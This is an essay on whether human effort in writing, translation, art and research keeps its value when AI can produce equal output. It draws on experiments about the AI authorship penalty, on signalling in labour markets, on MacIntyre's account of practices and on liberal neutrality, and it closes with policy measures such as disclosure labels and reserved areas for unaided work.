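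The American rule that copyright requires a human author could still help human artists indirectly. A record company that released an AI-generated song would own very little of it, so it has some reason to hire a songwriter. However, the Wolters Kluwer commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the ruling but predicts that it will have little practical effect. Thaler's application failed because he stated openly that no human was the author. An applicant who discloses that they rewrote one verse can claim that verse, and one who falsely claims to have rewritten a verse may never be caught.

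### Labels for human work

Writers' and musicians' organisations have drawn up their own rules, which are based on human authorship rather than ownership. In January 2025 the Authors Guild, the largest American organisation of professional writers, launched a "Human Authored" mark that authors can put on their books. Authors may use AI for minor purposes such as checking spelling, but they must write the text themselves. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, won a related protection after its 2023 strike. Under its agreement with the studios, AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit or pay.

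Music organisations have mostly set different limits on AI use. Since 2023 only human creators have been able to win a Grammy, though a song with some AI-generated material can qualify. ASCAP and BMI in the United States and SOCAN in Canada, which collect royalties for songwriters, announced in October 2025 that they would register partly AI-generated songs but not wholly AI-generated ones. The man who typed one sentence would not qualify under any of these rules. A songwriter who used AI to generate the backing track and wrote everything else would, but a novelist who used AI to generate a comparable part of a book couldn't use the Authors Guild's mark.

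Fairly Trained, a non-profit founded in 2024, offers a different kind of label, which certifies that AI companies train on licensed material. This answers the objection about theft but has no bearing on the value of human making, because a certified generator could still produce a song that nobody wrote.

The Authors Guild's mark depends mainly on authors' honesty. They sign an agreement to use it, and the Guild can pursue those who break it, but no reliable test can show that a person wrote a given page. Dishonest authors have the most to gain, and an honest author who asked a model how a chapter might end has to decide whether that use was minor. The mark also doesn't measure effort or judgment. A novelist who quickly writes a formulaic thriller without AI can display it, while one who spent three years arguing with a model over every scene, and kept some of its sentences, can't, though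 Cao might consider her more fully the author of her book. The makers of the "Not By AI" badge, which isn't tied to any profession, ask instead that people create at least 90% of the content, but nobody has explained how to measure that percentage for a novel.

Dutton's theory is a better defence of these labels than the claim that human work is superior. With an accurate label, readers know what kind of achievement they are admiring. The defence doesn't require the human book to be better, so it holds even when AI produces equally good work. It would also apply to the Portuguese novel. A press that printed the translator's name could truthfully tell readers that a person had chosen the words, and readers who wanted only the story could buy the other edition. The translator would keep her readers only if enough people still wanted her edition at a price that covered eight months of work.

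## What experiments show about how people value effort

A press that sold both editions of the Portuguese novel would learn how many readers preferred the translator's, but not why. Some might assume that a person's version reads better. Others might want words that a person chose, even if they read no better, and a few might just dislike AI companies. Psychologists try to separate these motives by showing participants the same work and varying only what they are told about who made it or how long it took.

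### Hours as a clue to quality

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004), in *The Effort Heuristic*, gave people a poem and told half of them that it had taken four hours to write and the other half eighteen. The eighteen-hour group rated the poem more highly and thought it was worth more money. Experiments with paintings and a suit of armour gave similar results, and the researchers concluded that people use effort as a heuristic, or rule of thumb, for quality. With the armour, they also varied how hard the quality was to judge, and the hours influenced people more when it was harder. People therefore seem to have used the hours at least partly as a clue to quality, since someone who cared about the hours themselves would have no reason to care less about them when the quality was easier to judge.

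Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated two of the experiments online in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. They found the painting result again, but not the poem result in their first attempt. A revised version of the poem experiment with new participants gave mixed results.

What people conclude from effort also depends on their ideas about art. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of Great Art and Untalented Artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent, and found that people's inferences from information about effort were easy to change. Long hours can suggest either dedication or a lack of talent. Admirers of Heifetz's effortless playing presumably believe that good art takes talent.

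### Liking what one has worked for

People tend to like a thing less when they have to work for it, which Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) call "effort discounting". They define effort as increasing mental or physical activity to meet a goal. But people sometimes like a thing more because they had to work for it, and psychologists call this combination the effort paradox. Rogers gives the example of people who order takeaways to save themselves trouble, even though cooking a meal from ingredients they went out and bought can be more rewarding.

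The best-known evidence for the second half of the paradox is the IKEA effect. Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely reported in 2012 that people would pay 63% more for a storage box they had assembled themselves than other people would pay for the same box ready-made. The effect disappeared when people took apart what they had built or failed to finish it, which fits Bradford's view that an achievement includes its product.

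*Work More, Then Feel More* describes an experiment in which 35 people each wrote an advertising slogan, some with more effort than others. Those who had worked harder rated their own slogans 4.84 on average, and the rest rated theirs 3.95. But when 24 independent judges scored the slogans, both sets averaged about 2.5 out of 7. The extra work had raised the writers' opinion of their slogans without improving the slogans. A translator who has worked hard on a book should probably be wary of her own opinion of it. She could still be right to be glad she translated it, since the judges scored only the slogans and not whether writing them was worthwhile.

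Some liking for effort may come from experience. If hard work has usually led to something good, people can start to enjoy the work itself, which the psychologist Robert Eisenberger called learned industriousness. They would then value effort for its own sake because they had first valued it as a means. Wolff (2024), in *On the specifics of valuing effort*, notes that people differ in how much they value effort, and that these differences are stable. There may therefore be no general answer to whether people value effort for its own sake, since some people do, for some activities, and many others prefer to avoid it.

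### The same story by a different author

Experiments on AI usually vary who is credited with a work without mentioning how long it took to make. In the largest series on writing, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Readers rated the same poem or story 6.2% lower on average if they thought an AI model had written it, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*. The researchers tried to shrink the gap by changing the narrator, describing AI's abilities, and giving the AI a name and a face, but nothing worked reliably. ChatGPT had written most of the samples, but the AI label also lowered ratings in the final experiment, where everyone read a prize-winning short story by a human. This suggests that readers weren't simply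 reacting to weak machine prose.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) pooled earlier experiments on how people respond to pictures credited to AI. The AI label had a small negative effect on how viewers saw basic features such as colour and on how much they liked the picture, and a moderate negative effect on how much meaning they found in it. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the analysis covered 191 measurements from experiments published between 2017 and 2024, and that the effect was weaker among younger people and stronger in online experiments than in laboratories or galleries. De Rooij told Dolan that many of the experiments presented AI as an independent artist, which isn't how artists normally use it, and so may have provoked a stronger reaction than real exhibitions would.

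Some experiments find almost no effect from naming the author. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 Americans one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI model from early 2025. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 when the story was credited to a human, 4.52 when it was credited to Claude, and 4.37 when no author was named. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, the experiment was too small to reliably detect a gap of about 4%, like the one between the human and AI labels, so it doesn't contradict the larger series. Nobody had predicted that the stories with no named author would be rated lowest, and that result may also be due to chance.

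Part of the disagreement may come from whether people see human and AI work side by side, as Jacobs, Pazhoohi and colleagues' title indicates: *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art*. Another possibility is that labels showing who made a work mostly help human work. According to MIT Sloan, Zhang and Gosline's *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* found that people thought better of work when they knew a person had made it, but didn't think worse of AI's work when they knew its source. If that is right, readers would value the translator's edition more for having her name on it, and wouldn't mind seeing the model named on the title page of the other edition.

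### What the label tells people

An authorship label suggests, among other things, how long the work probably took. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, readers typically guessed that a human author had spent 148 minutes on a 200-word story and that an AI had spent 6 minutes on the same story. Readers who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, even among those who thought an AI had written it, which looks like the effort heuristic again. But ratings hardly differed despite the 23-fold difference in guessed time, so the time can't have affected ratings much. The link could also run the other way, since readers who enjoy a story may assume that it took longer to write.

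Raj and colleagues tested another explanation, that readers rate AI writing lower because it seems inauthentic. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the lower ratings in every experiment that measured it, while perceived effort did so only in some. This kind of analysis can't establish that inauthenticity caused the lower ratings, since a reader who dislikes a story for any reason may well call it inauthentic. A more telling result is that readers marked a story down about as much when they believed a person had written it with AI's help as when they believed AI had written it alone. If readers had mainly been judging effort, they should have rated the story written with AI's help higher, because a person had done some of the work.

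General attitudes also affect how people judge work credited to AI. *Defending humankind* reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, who thought the same artwork was less creative and felt less awe at it when its label credited AI. The effect was strongest among those who believed that only humans can be creative. Todasco and Cesare found that readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend the story if it carried Claude's name, but readers who were keen on AI were not. So some of the label effect probably has little to do with the work or its author, and might fade as people get used to AI.

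People can judge a creator separately from the work. In *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, McGuire found no reliable difference between people's ratings of creative work made by a person with AI and work made by two people. But they thought less of the person who had worked with AI, partly because that person seemed to have made less effort. This is roughly how Danaher, Nyholm and their co-authors thought credit should work.

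### The same sympathy from a person or a machine

Effort seems even less important when people want comfort. For *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. People described an emotional situation and received a sympathetic reply. AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants found the reply more empathic and supportive than the others did, and it left them with more positive feelings and fewer negative ones. Those who suspected, without prompting, that the person had used AI rated the reply lower.

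The gap remained when the researchers varied the length of the replies, how long they took to arrive and which model wrote them. The gap came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care. Participants who wanted emotional engagement also preferred to hear from a person when they had the choice.

This pattern makes sense if people want to be cared about, not just to hear the right words. An AI can show that it has understood a problem, but "I'm so sorry, that must hurt" is valuable mostly because someone is sorry. The students who received ChatGPT-written condolences from Vanderbilt seem to have felt the same. The sender doesn't have to work hard, since a message that a friend wrote in ten seconds can be a great comfort.

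### Cover letters

Employers read cover letters for evidence about the applicant. They usually have no use for the letter itself, and they aren't looking for contact with the applicant's inner life. Under Spence's signalling model, cover letters should stop providing this evidence once tailored ones take little effort to write.

In *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied applications on Freelancer.com, a website where clients hire people for small jobs. They measured how closely each application fitted the client's post and found that clients would pay noticeably more for workers with tailored applications before language models became available, but not afterwards. They then built a model of the market to simulate what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. Workers in the top fifth for ability were hired 19% less often than before,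 and workers in the bottom fifth were hired 14% more often. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they show that when applications no longer signal ability, able workers lose jobs and clients hire weaker workers.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), by Jingyi Cui, Gabriel Dias and Justin Ye, studies an online labour platform that gave some workers a tool for drafting cover letters. Workers with the tool sent better-tailored letters and heard back from more employers. But the correlation between a letter's fit and the chance of a reply fell by 51%, and employers began to rely more on other information, such as past jobs on the platform. Workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were also more likely to get hired. Employers couldn't see the editing time, so either the editing improved the letters or the people who edited more were better candidates in other ways.

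Nobody in these markets seems to have valued the letters for their own sake. Once employers could no longer learn anything from the effort put into them, they stopped paying for it and looked for the same information elsewhere. We would expect this if people valued effort only as a sign of something else. Rubin's participants, by contrast, read the same words and still wanted them to come from a person.

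### What people pay for and choose

Giving a rating requires no sacrifice, so a better test is whether people will give up money or time for human work. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) asked 654 Americans to read the first part of a short story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Half the readers learned that GPT-4 had written it, and the other half believed that the novelist Jason Brown had. Everyone then said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of dull transcription they would do, to read the ending.

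The researchers drew a price at random. Readers whose limit was at least that high got the ending and paid that price, not their limit. A reader who would pay up to 20 cents has no reason to say 30, because she might then have to pay 25, and no reason to say 10, because she might miss the ending when it costs only 15.

Readers who thought AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower than other readers did, so the average rating in that group was lower than about 61% of the others' ratings. But they spent about as long reading, and they offered almost as many minutes for the ending and the same amount of money to within a fifth of a cent. About 37% of all participants said they would pay more for human writing, most often because they found it more meaningful or cared about writers' livelihoods. Even these participants did not offer less for the ending when they thought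 AI had written it.

The experiment has limits. Readers had already started the story and may have wanted to find out what happened, whoever wrote it. The sums were also tiny and the decisions private, whereas people who buy a human-made book may partly want others to see them do it. The result is still a reason not to use ratings to predict sales. In one of Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers could give up ten cents to read another sample, and the AI label also made no clear difference to how many did.

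Choices among pictures show a similar gap. In a public test in 2024, a blog asked 11,123 people to say which of 50 pictures a human had made and then to name their favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the answers in *Beauty Is Human*. The people who were most negative about AI art still chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, often without knowing it, compared with 60% for the most positive. People were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, even after allowing for how human it looked to everyone else. In an earlier experiment, where readers rated poems before guessing who wrote them, readers were also more likely to think a human had written the poems they liked. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people enjoy a work more because they think a person made it or decide that a person made it because they enjoyed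 it. If the second explanation is right, many people believe they prefer human art partly because they assume that the art they enjoy is human.

Some evidence suggests that AI labels change behaviour outside the laboratory. According to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, a 2025 analysis of TikTok data by Carney, Riveros and Tully found that viewers engaged less with videos after creators disclosed using AI. Viewers felt less connected to those creators and thought they had made less effort. Signs of greater effort could reduce the loss.

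Music streaming data are much larger in scale but harder to interpret. In October 2026 the streaming service Deezer said it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. These tracks accounted for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, typically from bots that play tracks to collect royalties. If AI tracks accounted for 2% of streams and 85% of those were fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks would make up about 0.3% of all streams.

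Deezer labels AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so most listeners never come across one, and low play counts don't show that listeners have rejected AI music. Most new songs by people get very few plays too, and streaming an old favourite isn't evidence of how a listener would react to a new AI song. Many listeners might not recognise AI music anyway. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people, commissioned by Deezer, 97% couldn't tell AI-generated tracks from human ones, although 80% wanted clear labels. Deezer now offers a setting that filters AI music out. The share of listeners who turn it on, and leave it on, would be better evidence of what they want than either the survey or the streams.

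### Being valued and being valuable

In his essay on photographing owls, Mares says that if a friend serves homemade bread, "we are rightly more impressed" than by a factory loaf that tastes the same. Experiments like these can test whether people are more impressed, by how much, and whether they would still be impressed on learning that the friend had used a bread machine, but they can't test whether people are right to be more impressed.

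If readers rate the same story lower when it is labeled as AI-written, the rating alone can't show whether they are prejudiced or responding to a real difference. If an experiment with the same design found that readers rated a story lower when they believed a woman had written it, most people would call the readers prejudiced rather than conclude that women's stories are worth less.

Whether a preference for human work is mistaken depends on the reason for it. If a human translation and an AI translation are equally good, a reader who wants the human one because she expects better sentences is mistaken, and someone could correct her by showing her both texts. Much of the effort heuristic is a mistake of this kind, and so is an employer's continued admiration for tailored letters after everyone has a tool that writes them. But a reader who wants to know how another person understood the novel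 isn't making this mistake. She cares where the book came from, as people do with Lincoln's pen. Rubin's participants also cared about the source of the replies they received, but AI had written every reply, so they valued care that nobody had given. They were deceived, but that doesn't show they were wrong to want a person to care.

The reader would need an argument like Bradford's or Marx's to show that she is right to care where the book came from, because a larger sample wouldn't show that.

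Low spending doesn't refute her either. Abel and Johnson's readers offered a few cents to find out how a story ended, which measures how much they wanted to know the ending. People can agree that something is worth having and still not pay for it, because they are short of money or expect others to pay.

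## From a valuable activity to an objection against AI

Even if the reader who wants the human edition is right, and the translator's eight months of work had a worth that the machine's text lacks, it doesn't follow that the editor who used the model did anything wrong. People who say that AI threatens human thought may mean that something good is disappearing (a regret), that someone has a complaint about this loss that others ought to answer (an objection), or that institutions should therefore limit the use of AI (a restriction). Each claim needs more support than the one before.

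The final value of an activity, on its own, supports regret at its loss but not an objection. If a gifted cellist retrains as a dentist, the world loses performances that would have been good for their own sake. Her friends may be sorry, but she hasn't wronged them. There are far too many valuable activities for people to keep them all going, so an activity's value can't by itself oblige anyone to continue it. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) builds this into an account of wrongdoing, on which an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Their reasons have to concern what the principle would do to somebody. The effect of translation's disappearance on translators and readers might be such a reason, but the value of translation considered apart from anyone's life is not.

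Restricting AI requires more justification than complaining about it. Many sound complaints are not matters for the law, such as that of someone whose friend forgot her birthday. Occasionally a restriction needs no complaint, since governments protect rare orchids without supposing that picking one wrongs anybody. Someone could defend human thought in the same way, but going without a machine that can translate, prove theorems and draft legal advice is a much greater sacrifice than leaving an orchid alone.

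### The argument in four premises

To reach an objection, an argument has to say who loses what, and why they can't simply carry on as before. The strongest version goes like this:

1. Some intellectual practices have goods that people can get only by taking part.
2. These practices need paid posts, teachers, audiences and problems that people work on together.
3. Cheap AI output removes those supports, even for people who never use AI.
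4. No equal good replaces what people lose.

So the people who took part, or would have taken part, have a complaint even if AI's work is no worse, nobody's work was stolen, and nobody is poorer. In the equal-output case, the translator keeps her income but can lose the other things her commissions gave her: an editor who questioned her choices, colleagues with the same difficulties, and readers.

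### Goods that only taking part can give

In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre imagines a clever seven-year-old who has no wish to learn chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of candy for playing and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as candy is the only reason to play, the child has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes the child will come to want what chess offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. If the child cheated then, he or she would be cheating only himself or herself.

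Candy given to a child for playing chess is an external good, because there are other ways to get it. The skill and imagination that chess develops are internal goods. People can describe them only by talking about chess or games like it, and only those who have played can properly judge them. Internal goods belong to practices. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) quotes MacIntyre's definition of a practice as a "coherent and complex form of socially established cooperative human activity" in which people's attempts to meet its standards gradually extend their idea of what it can achieve. Chess, farming and physics are practices, but noughts and crosses isn't. Literary translation probably is too, since translators have argued for centuries about how to carry over a joke or a dialect, and their arguments have changed what readers expect.

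In MacIntyre's account, portrait painting has two internal goods, the excellence of the portraits and the life of someone who spends years learning to make them. A machine could supply excellent portraits. Hadari and Koberda make the same point about mathematics, whose internal goods include knowledge, because who or what produced a paper need not affect the knowledge it provides. So the premise that some goods require taking part does not hold for excellent products, and has to rest on the life of the person who makes them.

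*When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives examples from outside the arts. Junior doctors at a case conference learn how their seniors handle uncertainty. People at a public hearing learn what it is to make a claim in front of others who can reply. An agency can publish a polished consultation without giving anyone that chance. A student may receive a perfect explanation and still never have defended a claim of her own.

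The premise is therefore easy to accept, but it proves less than it seems to. Nearly every activity, including stamp collecting, offers something that nothing else offers in quite the same form. The objection depends on whether people who lose one such good can find another as good, which is the subject of the fourth premise.

### What two popes have written about work

Catholic teaching offers a different reason to care about the person doing the work. In the 1981 encyclical (papal letter) *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II distinguishes work in the objective sense, meaning what people produce and the technology they use, from work in the subjective sense, meaning the act of a person who plans, decides and becomes more fully human by working. He puts the subjective sense first. The ancient world left manual work to slaves because it ranked people by the kind of work they did, whereas John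 Paul II holds that work has its dignity because a person does it. He sees technology as normally the worker's ally, but says it can become almost an enemy when it "supplants" people, taking away "all personal satisfaction and the incentive to creativity and responsibility".

In these terms, the output-oriented account is mistaken about which sense of work comes first. But if the dignity of work doesn't depend on the kind of work, the translator keeps it when she becomes a gardener, and translation has no special claim to protection. John Paul II accepts that old forms of work disappear as new ones appear, and that this may on the whole be normal. He also says that work is "for man" and not man "for work", which gives little reason to keep anyone in a job for the sake of tradition. The encyclical supports a clearer objection to a society in which most people never do anything that requires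 their own decisions.

Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum* (1891), and AI was bringing another. He issued an encyclical on AI in 2026. According to Catholic Stand's commentary on it, *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo wants to "disarm" AI by freeing it from monopoly control and from the race to build ever-larger models, and he rejects the idea that a full life means having more. The commentator is disappointed by the chapter on work, which in his view retreats to what earlier encyclicals said about the value of work and the dignity of the worker. His worry is fair, because the older teaching responded to employers who treated workers as tools, and it offers less to people whom no employer needs.

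### Whether a practice needs support

The obvious reply is that AI doesn't stop anyone from doing intellectual work for its own sake. The translator can still translate at home, and people can still prove theorems unaided. Wallace Stevens wrote some of the best American poems of the last century while working for an insurance company.

MacIntyre answers that practices don't survive for long without institutions. Chess needs clubs, physics needs laboratories and medicine needs hospitals, and those institutions have to deal in money and status. He distrusts them for that reason, since a university that competes for money can easily damage the inquiry it exists to support. But someone who translates a novel alone has only part of the practice, because nobody tells her when a joke isn't funny in English and she won't train other translators.

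Practices differ in how much support they need. Poets need time and a few good readers, and hardly any have ever made a living from poems. Advocates need courts, and a subject like the geometry of foliations takes years to learn from people who already know it, who need an income while they teach. The premise is therefore strong for research mathematics and law but weak for poetry. Literary translation is somewhere in between, because many translators already have other jobs, but few books reach readers without a publisher.

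### Losing company without using AI

The least obvious and most important of the four claims is that AI removes these supports even for people who never use it. This claim answers the reply that nobody is stopping people from doing the work themselves. The student who wrote her own letter and got no extra credit for it is one example. Her case shows a loss of evidence, but the argument also needs people to lose audiences and company.

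The best example is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions for free. Its value to each of them depends on how many others take part. If most take their questions to a chatbot instead, a programmer who has never used one finds fewer questions worth answering and fewer people to answer hers. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on the site fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to similar forums in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was harder to get.

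In *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, Ben-Porat builds a mathematical model in which a chatbot draws people away from a human forum and everyone can end up worse off, including those who left. Braess's paradox comes from the study of traffic. Suppose 4,000 drivers can take either of two routes to the same town. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so the narrow roads take 20 minutes and every journey takes 65. Then the council builds an instant shortcut that lets drivers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so each driver does better to use the narrow roads whatever the others do. Every journey now takes 80 minutes. In Ben-Porat's model, the chatbot plays the part of the shortcut.

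The model shows only that this can happen. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) makes a similar argument about creative work. Each person's distinctive ideas add to a pool that others draw on, so if writers all use AI to polish their own pieces, they may unintentionally shrink the pool. For novels and music, this is still mostly a forecast. AI tracks get very little genuine listening, and chess has more players than ever. The changes already seen in programmers' forums and cover letters may be a poor guide to what will happen to translators.

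### Whether something as good comes along

In 1492 Johannes Trithemius, a German abbot, wrote a book in praise of scribes, which he had printed two years later. Printing had been spreading for about forty years, and he wanted his monks to go on copying manuscripts by hand. Some of his reasons were about quality, since parchment lasts longer than paper. Others were about the benefit to the monk, because copying kept him from idleness and helped him take in the scriptures more deeply.

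Trithemius may well have been right about how copying benefited monks. But few people think that printers wronged the scribes, or that the scribes' successors have a complaint today. New technology has ended many other skilled practices too. If those losses were merely regrettable, a defender of human intellectual work has to explain why losing it to AI would be different.

The best available answer is that AI may take over many intellectual practices at once, along with any new ones that appear. When copying ended, there was more to read, more to write and more need for people who could do both, so a clever monk had plenty of other intellectual practices to join. Tasioulas (2024), in *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS*, treats achievement as the core value of work and warns that losing it could leave a void that neither a basic income nor passive enjoyment would fill. Tasioulas leaves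 open where people would find achievement instead. If they found it in sport, in raising children, or in projects that AI makes possible, the fourth premise would be false. Nobody knows yet whether they would. The premise is more plausible for someone who has given twenty years to a practice than for a child who can still choose among the practices that exist when she grows up.

Few people have ever had such work. Most people's jobs have never let them spend eight months on a novel, and a cleaner might fairly ask why the state should worry about translators now when it never worried about her. Tasioulas would partly dispute the contrast, because he thinks academics underrate the achievement in jobs that need no degree, and that the problem with those jobs is often the pay and conditions. Students, readers and amateurs also take part in intellectual practices without being paid. When only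 a few people have something good, that is usually a reason to spread it. Still, if public money is short, the cleaner's claim on it looks at least as strong as the translator's.

### Patients, the poor and the good life

People who need the results of intellectual work have the strongest claims in favor of using AI. Lederman calls it narcissistic to mourn the end of disease because it leaves one with no one to save, and the same charge applies to anyone who would slow a cure to keep researchers busy. Poor people gain from cheap legal help. Even in literature, a press that uses AI to translate a novel overnight can afford to publish twenty more that no one would have paid to translate, and their authors gain readers.

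The complaint can be real even when a more urgent one outweighs it. The two also conflict less often than the examples suggest, since a hospital can use AI to choose a treatment and still hold a case conference so that its junior doctors learn. If the delay would harm a patient, the patient should come first. If it only means that a novel comes out in autumn instead of spring, the reasons against the translator's complaint are much weaker, though the readers of the twenty other novels still count.

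An objection from political philosophy is harder to answer by distinguishing cases. Many liberals think the state shouldn't favour one idea of the good life over another, and "a life of intellectual effort is better" looks like one such idea. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), says that justice doesn't allow a government to subsidise universities, opera or theatre on the ground that they are intrinsically valuable, if the people who pay get no compensating benefit. On this view, someone who would rather spend her freed time fishing shouldn't have to fund other people's mathematics.

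Defenders sometimes answer that the state already isn't neutral, because governments fund AI research and buy AI tools for schools. That is true, but liberals usually ask for neutral reasons rather than neutral effects, and a government can have ordinary reasons for wanting better software. Ronald Dworkin gives a better answer in his 1985 essay *Can a Liberal State Support Art?* He thinks the state may support culture to pass on a rich range of possibilities, without declaring any of them the best way to live. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argues that people can't lead autonomous lives without an adequate range of worthwhile options, and that many options exist only because a society maintains them.

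Hadari and Koberda's case for stewardship, or keeping a chance open for later generations, relies on a similar idea. They acknowledge that it needs moral premises, above all that taking part is a component of human flourishing. A strict neutralist will reject that premise. Dworkin's version doesn't need it, but supports a weaker conclusion because AI may add more options than it removes. His version would justify keeping human mathematics available, though perhaps not much of it.

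### Favouring our own kind

Perhaps people who prefer human work are just favouring their own species. Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) popularised the word "speciesism" for giving less weight to animals' interests merely because they aren't human, which Singer compares to racism. *It's OK to be biased towards humans*, a post on LessWrong, readily accepts the charge of bias. Its writer notes that people arguing about AI art keep asking whether the machine learns as humans do, as though it should then be treated like a human. The writer would rather say that AI isn't human, however many human-like properties it has, and that nobody needs a further reason to put humans first. Some commenters objected that this is arbitrary. One argued that smashing a statue of a person is fine, but not because the statue lacks some essence of humanness, and that moral consideration should depend on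 the capacity to suffer or to fare well.

The commenter is probably right about moral status, but the charge of speciesism applies only if someone is wronged. Singer objects that animals suffer because people discount their interests. If today's language models have no interests, a reader who chooses the translator's edition discounts nobody's. Her choice is more like going to hear a friend's band when a better one is playing across town. If some future AI did have interests, she would owe it consideration, which might include not deleting it, but she still wouldn't have to choose its translation.

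Partiality toward humans has a different weakness here, which people tend to miss in the debate about species. The editor, the readers who want a cheap book and the novelist in Lisbon are human too, so it doesn't settle whether to side with them or with the translator.

### When everyone's reasonable choice undoes the practice

The replies so far have considered each person's choice separately, which makes it hard to blame anyone. The editor saved money, the reader bought the cheaper book, and the student used the tool her classmates were using. The best reply to "nobody is stopping you" is that such choices can add up to a result that most of the people making them didn't want.

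Suppose a hundred small presses all value having a community of skilled translators. A press that switches to AI saves $9,000 but weakens the community by an amount worth $200 to each of the hundred presses, itself included. It ends up $8,800 better off whatever the others do, so each press has a good reason to switch. Once all of them have switched, each has saved $9,000 and lost $20,000 worth of something it valued. No press was careless or greedy, and one that held out alone would have preserved almost none of the community.

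Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, found something close to this among parents. In one experiment, they asked 993 American parents of teenagers how much they would pay for three months of a premium AI plan for their child, worth $60. The parents answered several times, each time assuming that a different share of other teenagers in their state used AI. As that share rose from 20% to 80%, the average offer rose by more than 60%. Some parents had also read about the Turkish experiment, in which pupils did worse in mathematics once they lost access to the chatbot. These parents came to believe that unrestricted AI harms reasoning skills, but they offered just as much for it. But 57% of them said they would prefer a world in which no students were allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the other parents.

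The published version, *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026), concludes that overcoming this kind of pressure may take collective policy. The evidence about schools is good, but only the parents' offers could cost them real money, not their stated wish for a world without AI. School marks are also partly competitive, so one child's gain is another's loss, whereas nobody falls behind her neighbours by reading a human translation. Presses do face real pressure because they compete on price, but it works differently.

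People can also keep using a product they wish didn't exist. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) found that many college students who used TikTok would have preferred that it didn't exist. The Hamilton Project, an American economic policy group, reports that TikTok users would on average have paid $24 to have it switched off for everyone on their campus, themselves included, for four weeks. They wanted money to give it up alone, so someone looking only at what people buy would have taken them for satisfied customers.

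The argument about intellectual practices still lacks evidence that most people want to keep them. Abel and Johnson's readers offered no more money for a story by a person than for one by AI. They may have been indifferent, or they may have thought that paying more was useless unless others did too. Asking readers how much they would pay for all presses to keep some human translators, as the economists asked about TikTok, would help distinguish these explanations. If most would pay nothing, the practice has lost public support and there is no coordination problem.

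If most would give something, the complaint is against the bodies that could set common terms and don't, such as publishers' associations, universities and governments. It isn't against the editor, just as a complaint about an overfished bay isn't against any one boat. The mathematicians' declarations are best read as attempts by a profession to agree on shared terms before its members' separate choices determine them.

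### Measures short of a ban

Because the objection is to uncoordinated adoption, it supports milder measures than a ban, and they rest on different premises.

Disclosure is the easiest to defend because it needs only the premise that people may reasonably care how something was made. A critic who rejects all four numbered premises can still accept it. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) defends it on stronger grounds for ethics research. It argues that philosophy consists partly in people recognising one another as members of a community of inquiry, so hiding AI use damages a philosopher's work but using AI openly doesn't. Some academics reply that the burden of the paperwork is easy to see and the benefits of working freely with AI are not. That may be true of long logs of every prompt, but it hardly applies to a sentence on the title page. The larger limitation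 is that disclosure gives people information, and information didn't change what the parents were willing to pay.

A reserved area is a part of a practice in which people agree to work without AI, as they do in a chess tournament. A journal could keep one issue a year for unaided work, and a prize could exclude AI. Some school districts have limited their pupils' use of it. These measures depend on the premise that AI affects people who don't use it. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to work unaided could do so without a reserved area. France has done something similar for songs in French since the 1990s by requiring radio stations to play them as a large share of their popular music, about 40% under the original rule. The quota protects an audience for these songs while leaving everyone free to record in English.

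Reserves for human work do well where people come for the activity, and much less well where someone only wants the result. Tasioulas warns that people whose jobs survive only because the government has held AI back may feel that their work is pointless, like people in unnecessary jobs in the Soviet Union. A law that forced presses to hire translators would risk that, but a publisher's list that readers chose because people translated it would not, as long as there were such readers.

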